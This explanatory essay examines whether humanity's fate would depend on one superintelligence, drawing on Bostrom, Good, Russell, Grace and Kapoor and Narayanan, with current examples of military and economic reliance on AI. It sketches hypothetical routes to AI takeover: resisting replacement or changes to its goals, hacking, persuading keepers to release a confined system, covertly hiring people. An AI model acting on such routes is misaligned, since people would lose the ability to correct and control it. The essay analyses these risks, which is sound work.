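# Would humanity's future depend on a single superintelligence?

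## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that if people ever do, the machine could become very powerful. He compared humanity's position then to that of gorillas now, whose fate depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In the same way, he wrote, "the fate of our species would depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence."

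The comparison rests on a short account of how humans came to dominate the planet. Many animals are stronger than we are, but humans have a modest advantage in general intelligence, which they used to develop language, technology and complex societies. Each generation built on the work of the one before, so the modest advantage compounded into a huge one. Machines more intelligent than humans might pull away from us as we did from the apes. Bostrom starts from this account, though critics read the history differently.

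Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, humans have a hand in designing their successors. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described this advantage as "we get to build the stuff". The wording on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book is "we get to make the first move". He suspected that people would get only one chance to use this advantage, since an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The argument is conditional on superintelligence being built. Bostrom did not argue that this was near, and he warned his readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

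In Bostrom's comparison, gorillas depend on several billion humans who have no common plan for them, whereas humanity would depend on one machine. The *single-agent claim* is that after superintelligence, humanity's future would depend mostly on the choices of one agent. The weaker *collective claim* is that it would depend mostly on AI systems taken together, however many there are. Most of the older warnings about thinking machines are closer to the collective claim, and the idea of a single agent appeared fairly late.

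### From Erewhon to the gorilla problem

The worry that machines will take over from people is older than the computer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces it to 1847, when the editor of an American religious journal railed against mechanical calculators, and then to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country bans machinery after a civil war over whether machines will one day supersede people. Alan Turing had Butler in mind in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, when he said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". He was plainly imagining many machines, which would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage.

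The mechanism behind the claim came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park. In an early version, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. More money would buy a machine with the potential of a human baby, and a little more would buy one with the potential of a baby Newton. People would then educate that machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

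Three years later, Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell remarks that people who repeat the passage usually leave out this condition. They also tend to forget that Good was hopeful. Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, which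 Russell attributes to alarm at Cold War nuclear brinkmanship. Good refers to a *first* machine in the passage, but gives no reason there to think it would rule alone.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to describing dependence. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back: "We would survive at their sufferance." With luck, he said, they might keep us as pets. Minsky was talking about computers in charge of a nation's economy or its nuclear defences, and Darrach had asked why nobody would simply unplug them. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Soviet Union, which he put about three years behind in AI, would then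 have the United States at its mercy. The danger he described came as much from people's need for the machines and from rivalry between countries as from the intelligence of any one computer.

In the same article, Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist within three to eight years, and that its powers would be incalculable some months after that. Colleagues whom Darrach consulted estimated fifteen years. They were all badly wrong about the date, which is a reason to be cautious about dates but only weak evidence about what would happen if such a machine arrived. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the remark about pets to argue that people should not want even a kind superintelligence above them.

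The idea of a single agent comes from Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that it might then be stable forever. One possible route was a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology that gives one agency a decisive lead, which it uses to keep everyone else from catching up. Nine years later, *Superintelligence* combined this route with Good's intelligence explosion to argue that humanity's fate could depend on one machine.

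Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, gave the comparison its usual name. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. Russell again writes of machines in the plural, and the problem would arise with one superintelligence or with thousands. He too stresses that people can act first. He writes that the arrival of superintelligent AI would resemble the arrival of a superior alien civilisation, except that AI is "something over which we have some say".

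The question was hypothetical for most of this history, but it is less so now. As of late 2026, no public AI system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, the kind of work Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

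### The terms of the argument

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers any kind of intellect, whatever it runs on and whether or not it is conscious. But it excludes machines that excel at only one thing, such as the chess program Deep Fritz.

Bostrom describes an *intelligence explosion* as an event in which a system goes from fairly modest abilities to radical superintelligence in a short time. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an early version of the system designs a better version, which is then better at designing the next. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom measures it from when a machine matches an ordinary adult equipped with modern information sources and tools to when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours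 or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories don't include the wait before a takeoff begins, so one could expect a long wait followed by a very short takeoff.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An agent with such an advantage could still leave its rivals alone, so Bostrom asks separately whether it would suppress them and form a singleton.

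The word *singleton* causes the most confusion, because Bostrom's concept is much wider than the single ruling machine it suggests. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could meet that description, and so could a democratic world republic whose citizens elect its leaders and pursue very different aims. Even a moral code with nobody in charge of it could qualify. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted it and can detect and punish cheats, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. All these arrangements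 can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The world could therefore have a singleton without a superintelligence, or go a long time with a superintelligence but no singleton.

*Alignment* is how far an AI system's goals match what its developers or humanity intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, though not necessarily out of malice. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the whole medical literature, picks out millions of promising compounds, and gives every living person tumours so that it can test all the compounds at once. Alignment concerns what a powerful system would do with its power. Whether humanity's future would depend on the system is a separate question, about whether it would have that power.

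### The argument, step by step

Bostrom does not number his premises. They are spread over several chapters of *Superintelligence*, and one can set them out like this:

1. Much greater intelligence brings much greater power.
2. One AI system gets far ahead of all the others.
3. That system can turn its lead into lasting control.
4. It acts as one agent, with one set of goals.

Therefore humanity's future depends mostly on that agent's choices.

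Bostrom's summary has fewer steps. The first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, which would put it in a position to form a singleton and shape the future. What happened after that would depend on its motivations. Spelling out the steps shows what each contributes. If intelligence did not bring power, the leading system might be only a brilliant adviser whom people could ignore. If its lead did not last, people might be at its mercy for six months before several rivals caught up. Readers most often overlook the premise that the leader would act as one agent. A company or a country can be far ahead of its competitors and still consist of people who quarrel, leak secrets and change sides. Bostrom suggests that an AI system could avoid much of this, because its parts, unlike human employees, need not have preferences of their own.

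The conclusion leaves open whether the agent would treat people well. Bostrom also argues that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, but that argument requires two more theses. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would often have the same reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Someone who rejected both theses could still accept that humanity would depend on a single superintelligence, but expect the dependence to turn out well.

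The collective claim drops the premises that one system gets far ahead and that whatever holds the power acts as one agent. It rests on the two remaining premises, that greater intelligence brings greater power and that those who have the power can make it last, and applies them to AI systems taken together. On this claim, the future of people would depend mostly on what the systems did, whether there were five of them or five million, even if rival firms owned them and they were at odds over nearly everything.

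If the one agent is an AI system, the single-agent claim implies the collective claim, but not vice versa. Evidence that rival developers stay close behind the leader would therefore count against only the single-agent claim, while a good argument that intelligence brings little power would weaken both. The gorilla comparison by itself illustrates only the collective claim, since humans came to control the fate of gorillas without a leader, a plan or even much agreement among themselves.

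## What would it mean for humanity's fate to depend on one agent?

Someone who says that humanity would depend on a superintelligence could mean that it could choose to do harm and humanity could do nothing about it, or that humanity would be in danger only if it stopped working. A patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon in the first way and on the ventilator in the second.

*Dependence through power* means that an agent could decide what happens to people no matter what they do, so their future depends on its choices. *Dependence through reliance* means that people need a system to keep working, so they would be harmed if it failed or if someone shut it down, stole it or altered its goals.

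People can be in an agent's power without needing it, and the reverse is also possible. Wild gorillas don't need humans for food or company, yet humans could wipe them out. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that rules the world but is almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions. People might need very little from such a machine, except security if it provided that, but it could still overrule all of them. In the opposite case, a perfectly obedient AI system might run a country's water supply. It would have no power over anyone, but people could die if it broke down or a hostile government stole it.

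In practice, reliance can turn into power. Minsky's computers would be too vital to switch off, so whoever controlled them would have a great deal of leverage, as would the computers themselves if they had aims of their own.

### A test for dependence

Humanity's fate can depend on one agent to a greater or lesser degree. We can roughly measure this by comparing how much the outcome would change if the agent chose differently while human choices stayed the same with how much it would change if humans chose differently while the agent's choices stayed the same. If the first change is much larger, the outcome depends mostly on the agent.

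This invented example gives the chances of a good future once a superintelligence exists, for two possible agents and two policies that people might follow.

| | Human policy A | Human policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign agent | 95% | 90% |
| Hostile agent | 10% | 5% |

Replacing the benign agent with the hostile one causes a drop of 85 percentage points under either policy, while replacing policy A with policy B causes a drop of only 5 points under either agent. People in this world still have some influence, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the agent's character.

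The answer depends on which alternatives one compares. If A and B are two ways of taxing data centres, the choice between them will naturally matter little. The human policies have to include the most effective things people could still do, such as switching the agent off. If that worked, human choices would greatly change the outcome, and the agent would not have much power. To measure reliance, one varies what happens to the system instead of what it chooses, for instance by comparing a year in which it runs normally with a year in which it fails for a month.

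The same method separates the single-agent claim from the collective claim. Changing one person's attitude to gorillas would hardly affect the gorillas' prospects, but changing everyone's could save or doom them. With many AI systems, we would vary one system while holding the rest fixed, then vary them all together. The single-agent claim requires that varying one system alone makes most of the difference to humanity's fate, while for the collective claim it is enough that varying them all does.

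The table describes only the period after the agent exists. Before then, people can affect which agent they get. Suppose the chance of a benign agent is 50% and people will follow policy A. The chance of a good future is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%. If earlier work on alignment raises the chance of a benign agent to 80%, the chance of a good future rises to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. This gain of 25.5 points is about five times the difference that choosing between A and B makes once the agent exists.

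The gain is the 30-point improvement in the odds multiplied by the 85-point gap between the two agents. So the more the future will depend on the agent's character, the more it is worth trying to shape that character beforehand. One can consistently believe that people will have little say later but have a lot of influence now. The 30 points are an assumption, and nobody knows how far human effort could shift the odds.

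Dependence is also different from harm. People under the benign agent have a 95% chance of a good future, but they depend on that agent as much as people under the hostile agent depend on the hostile one. Small children depend almost entirely on their parents, and most parents treat them well. Sparrow objects to dependence itself, even on a kind master, and that objection gives no reason to expect cruelty.

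### How reliance could grow without a takeover

People can come to rely on AI without anyone seizing power. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and patch them fast enough. If AI makes fraud subtler and more frequent, auditors may need AI to detect it. Cotra argues that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

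Each of these steps is reasonable for the organisation that takes it, because holding out would make it an easy target. The process would be hard to reverse for the same reason, since a country that gave up its AI defences alone would be exposed to everyone who had kept theirs. But this is an argument for reliance on AI in general, not on one system, just as police forces can rely on cars while buying them from several manufacturers. To reach reliance on one system, Cotra adds the condition that one company pulls so far ahead that no other AI can defend against its own. In that case, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", the AI model made by Anthropic.

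The US military has already relied on a single AI provider, Anthropic. The company signed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and Claude became the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic then refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As the dispute grew, an official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

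The Pentagon nonetheless declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The data company Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven, its platform for military intelligence analysis and targeting, and rebuild parts of the software. The head of one security contractor said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some users stalled, hoping the two sides would settle.

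The move went faster than that. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was about 90% complete for classified systems. Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", and said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. A Korean news story based on BBC reporting, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, said that Claude's use would end in early October, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

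Michael has an obvious interest in saying that the switch went well. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement, or even that it has fully stopped using Anthropic's technology. They object more to the military renting most of its AI, which limits its ability to control or inspect the models behind life-and-death decisions. The same objection applies to the new suppliers. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic within months because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold rival models, but it still relied on AI. Because the crisis came from a dispute between a company and a government, and not from any choice Claude made, it shows reliance on AI rather than an AI exercising power.

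Outages give a cleaner measure, since users don't choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Slides by Xiaoxue He, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, report a 5.6% fall in retail investors' trading volume. So some investors were relying on one provider, but nearly all trading continued without it. Users can also work around a longer interruption. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study more than 36,000 software developers there and in other European countries. The ban affected the quantity and quality of Italian developers' output, but they could easily get round it with a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

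Heavy users find it harder to do without AI altogether. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without language models. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The participants also found that they understood their work better when they did it themselves. Because the researchers chose heavy users, the study is weak evidence about the average worker.

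METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found the same reluctance by accident while paying experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder, and programmers who don't want to work without AI may still be able to.

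Most of these people could have switched to another model, so relying on AI need not mean relying on one provider. But several providers can fail at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and Gemini users also reported problems (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*).

### The comparison with nuclear command

People already depend to an extreme degree on the power one person holds. The US president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this arrangement to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948. The president need not consult anyone. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) explains that once the president gives the order, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop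 it. Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up the telephone "and in 25 minutes, 70 million people will be dead". Lewis and Tertrais (2019) open *The Finger on the Button* with this remark and compare the nine nuclear-armed states, several of which give a single leader the legal authority to order a nuclear strike.

On the test above, this counts as very heavy dependence, because changing only the president's choices could turn an ordinary afternoon into one of the worst in history. Yet most people don't need the president's launch codes day to day. Knight-Boyle mentions reports that Bill Clinton lost his for months. Governments that count on nuclear deterrence do rely on the system, but relying on it is different from being one of its possible targets.

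The comparison shows that one person's decision can matter enormously without any superintelligence. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though other modellers expect much less smoke and milder effects. The paper considers direct extinction unlikely. The comparison is a weaker guide to what living under a superintelligence would be like, because a launch order can only destroy or threaten. No president can use warheads to settle what people everywhere will believe, what work they will do or which technologies they may develop, as an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might. No nuclear-armed leader has such an advantage, since a strike on another nuclear power invites retaliation.

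The two cases also differ in duration. A nuclear war could do permanent damage, but the authority to start one passes from each president to a successor, who can change the policy. A superintelligence need not age, retire or face an election, and Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might prevent internal challenges indefinitely.

People can also contest nuclear authority in ways that might not work against a superintelligence. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. A leader has the authority, but other people have to pass on the order, unlock the weapons and fire them. This is a weak safeguard, because US commanders must carry out a lawful order (Congressional Research Service, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, 2024). But a president still depends on other people to launch the weapons, and a machine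 that controlled its own hardware would not need them.

Countries can also divide the authority to use nuclear weapons among more people. In Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, a prime minister is expected to make that decision with others, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In the United States, 61% of people are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict a first strike. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks the bills are unlikely to pass. She also describes a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a small example of people limiting machines' power in advance.

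A badly governed country also faces pressure from outside. Bostrom writes that other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform or revolution. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other state to overtake it and nowhere to emigrate to.

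## Does greater intelligence give an agent power over people?

A president has power over nuclear weapons by holding office, but a newly built AI system would hold no office, own nothing and command nobody. Anyone who expects people to depend on such a system therefore has to explain how intelligence could give it power. Both the single-agent claim and the collective claim need that explanation.

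In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money. Most rich people have plenty of power in this sense, but nobody's survival depends on them. For humanity's future to depend on an agent because of its power, the agent would need enough power to get its way even when people resisted.

### How intelligence could turn into resources

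Chimpanzees are stronger than people and tigers have sharper teeth and claws, yet people keep both in zoos. Bostrom attributes this to humans' modest advantage in general intelligence, and he expects a much larger advantage to give an agent much more power. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between a person and a beetle than the gap between a scientific genius and an average person.

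In *Superintelligence* he lists six abilities that would be strategically useful, and calls great superiority in any of them a "superpower".

| Ability | What an agent could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Better versions of itself, and through them any abilities it lacks |
| Strategy | Plans for distant goals that still work when intelligent opponents resist |
| Persuasion | Human helpers, and influence over companies and governments; a confined system might talk its keepers into releasing it |
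| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, and control of infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance systems that its opponents don't have |
| Economic productivity | Income to spend on hardware, services and influence |

Each of these abilities can help a system gain the others. Suppose a system is exceptional only at writing software. It could earn or steal money, rent computers, run more copies of itself and have some of them work on a better successor. It could also pay people to do physical jobs without telling them who employed them. Bostrom thinks a system good enough at improving itself could eventually acquire the other five abilities.

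*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the last step of the argument, in which a superintelligence would probably foresee and counter any attempt to control it. This would make it "virtually impossible for humans to regain control" once it acted against them. This step assumes that superior ability is enough, but everything listed in the table also requires something that thinking can't supply, such as a listener to persuade, a network to break into or a laboratory to work in.

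### Did intelligence make humans powerful?

Grace (2022) gives the fullest set of objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Her objections mainly concern a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Bostrom's threshold is much higher, and some of her objections weaken as the system's advantage over humans grows.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of what other people, including Alice, have worked out and passed on. He can also coordinate with strangers through banks and the internet, whereas Alice's best opportunity is an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without a society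 gets you "nearly nothing". Being smarter than other people doesn't help a great deal within a society either, since geniuses today live much like everyone else.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. If so, a superintelligent machine would be competing with a whole civilisation. Bostrom would partly agree, because the takeoff he describes ends only when a machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. They disagree about how much power a system could gain before that point.

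Grace thinks greater intelligence doesn't give an agent much power over people. One person adds almost nothing to the world's technology, so someone twice as clever gets a larger share of what everybody can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. By her reckoning, anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

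An agent's power also depends on what society lets it do. A person's power would change greatly if they lost their citizenship or became president, though their intelligence would stay the same. People might not let AI systems own property, vote or draw wages. The owners would then sell the systems' work and keep the money, and most of the resulting knowledge would become available to everyone. People may also distrust AI systems whose goals they can't check, and give important jobs to someone else even if the AI would do them slightly better.

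Grace adds that AI agents should be compared with people who have the best available tools. An AI agent that makes art would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. Agents can still keep the final goal in mind at every step and avoid the effort of passing work between a person and a tool. She expects that effort to matter mainly in quick, unimportant tasks, since using a calculator adds little work to a large financial decision. Some tasks also leave little room for anyone to do better, and she suggests that forks, for example, are already about 95% as good as they can be.

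Grace's last group of examples compares intelligence with other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, "isn't a major force in the world". Grace also answers the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. She notes that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be as wide as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Chess programs took about four decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997.

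That is decent evidence that the human range is wide, but weak evidence about a mind far outside that range. The income figures also come from societies whose laws stop clever people from taking what they can, so they support Grace's point about permission more than the idea that intelligence is weak.

Grace also points out that the usual argument for AI risk would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and do things no individual could, yet people more or less keep them in check. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or quit. Grace accepts that such an answer might work, but says the argument for AI risk then has to include it. Bostrom therefore needs his premise that the leading system acts as one agent, especially once there are many copies of it.

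### What changes when AI works in teams

Grace guessed in 2022 that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If so, she said, her point about shared knowledge might make little difference in the end. Today's models learn from a large part of the written record before anyone uses them, so they start out much closer to Bob than to Alice. A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model.

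To illustrate the scale, suppose a developer sets 10,000 agents to work on one famous mathematical problem, and they solve it in 100 hours.

That comes to a million agent-hours in just over four days, or 500 working years at 2,000 hours a year. If we count the Manhattan Project as a hundred thousand people working for three years, it took 300,000 working years, which is 600 times as many. The comparison is very rough, because an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Still, Grace assumed in the factor of a hundred thousand that a new AI system would count as about one worker, and this one would count as thousands. A developer who wants a larger team needs more chips, but doesn't have to find and train more mathematicians.

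Mathematics is also where one would expect AI to overtake humanity most easily, as Grace pointed out in a footnote. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve one either, so the first AI that can has overtaken everyone while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. The agents in the example would need no laboratory or licence, and a computer could check their proof. By contrast, most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran industrial plants, and ten thousand mathematicians could not have enriched uranium without such plants.

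The ability to run AI in large teams weakens the objections about scale and coordination, but it doesn't show that AI can do without human ideas. Agents that built their proof on mathematicians' earlier work would be drawing on the shared stock of human ideas, as Grace describes.

Her objection about legal standing remains unanswered, because even an excellent proof would give the agents no money, property or rights unless people chose to grant them. Physical access and slow experiments also remain obstacles. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a cleverer researcher may design a better trial, or need fewer trials, but can't shorten the five years. People could choose to remove some of these obstacles, for example by letting AI systems run laboratories or hold money.

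### Can people keep capability from becoming power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think its power has to increase with them. They argue that humans became powerful through technology while their biology barely changed.

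Kapoor and Narayanan describe two steps by which people could lose control. A more capable system acquires more power, and then it uses that power against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the first. They want developers and users to borrow ordinary methods from security engineering, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

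They also think people will have time to do this, because technologies spread slowly. Electricity did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, then change how they hired and trained workers. In medicine, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

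Learning through practice in the real world is slow too. The game-playing program AlphaZero could improve within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Organisations also hold much unwritten knowledge, and societies are unlikely to permit rapid experiments on people or economic policy. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a system could not overcome these limits by improving its own design, because many of them are outside the system.

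Some of their numbers are out of date. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it can spread quickly where the work is digital and the users are keen. The pattern of slow adoption has held up better elsewhere. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in 2026 that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable to automation.

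Slow diffusion restrains an AI system only if the system depends on people adopting it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process" of adoption by organisations. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the point applies equally to an AI system that acts against its owners. They recommend resilience, which includes using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them, and screening orders for materials that could go into biological weapons. This is sensible advice, but it relies on defenders being fast. Hospitals and water companies are slow to adopt new defences, so slow diffusion may help the attacker.

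Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan sums this up as "most tasks aren't like chess". Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than let the machine choose every move. If strategy or hacking became like chess, the pair would match the machine only as long as the machine cooperated. Against a misaligned system, people would need other AI systems they could trust that were about as capable.

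Whether the important abilities are like chess is partly an empirical question. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, persuasion and much of strategy would come off Bostrom's list of sources of overwhelming superiority, but hacking and technology research would remain.

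They also acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over power may be greatest, and they decline to predict what comes after the advanced but not superintelligent AI they describe. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They make a good case that capable AI need not become powerful in the coming decades if people keep its access narrow. But Cotra argues that any organisation that holds out against adopting AI defences becomes an easy target, which is a reason to doubt that people will keep AI's access narrow.

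### Does an agent need to predict the future?

The superintelligence that Swoboda and colleagues describe might predict human behaviour with great accuracy. But physics limits how far ahead any agent can predict some things, however intelligent it is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this point on chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome.

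Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An initial uncertainty ε therefore becomes 5ⁿ × ε after n bounces, and prediction fails once this is as large as a disk of width L. Solving for n gives

n = log(L/ε) / log 5.

If a disk is 2.5 centimetres wide, someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict two bounces. Someone who knows it to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, can predict 12. Ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces, and nobody can measure the ball's position much more finely than that.

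Parts of the human brain may be unpredictable in a similar way, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). This undermines stories in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that no human could follow but that ends as the AI planned. In a long enough chain, no amount of intelligence would let the AI predict where its remark would lead.

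Most plans for gaining power don't need such a chain. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. One reason, given in a comment on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, is that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims again instead of calculating twelve bounces ahead. Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't require predicting unpredictable events.

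The replies seem right. People control the fate of gorillas without being able to predict where any particular gorilla will be next week. But an agent that corrects its course as it goes has to keep observing the world and acting on it. A system with robots, cameras and a bank account could do that. A system that could send only one message from a sealed computer would have to get everything right in advance, so the limits on prediction would matter most in that case.

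### How far does the gorilla comparison go?

The history of humans and gorillas shows that one species can come to control another's fate without being stronger or bearing it any malice. The other species doesn't have to understand what is happening, either. This is only one case, though, and a more intelligent species doesn't always control a less intelligent one, as elephants and gnats show.

Gorillas' dependence on humans is weaker evidence that intelligence by itself brings power. People tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they posed little threat to gorillas as a species. Gorillas came to depend on us after humans had farms, guns, roads and a population of several billion. This fits Grace's account better than one based on individual brainpower. It isn't very comforting, however, because AI systems don't have to spend tens of thousands of years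 accumulating what humans know. Their developers give them much of it in training.

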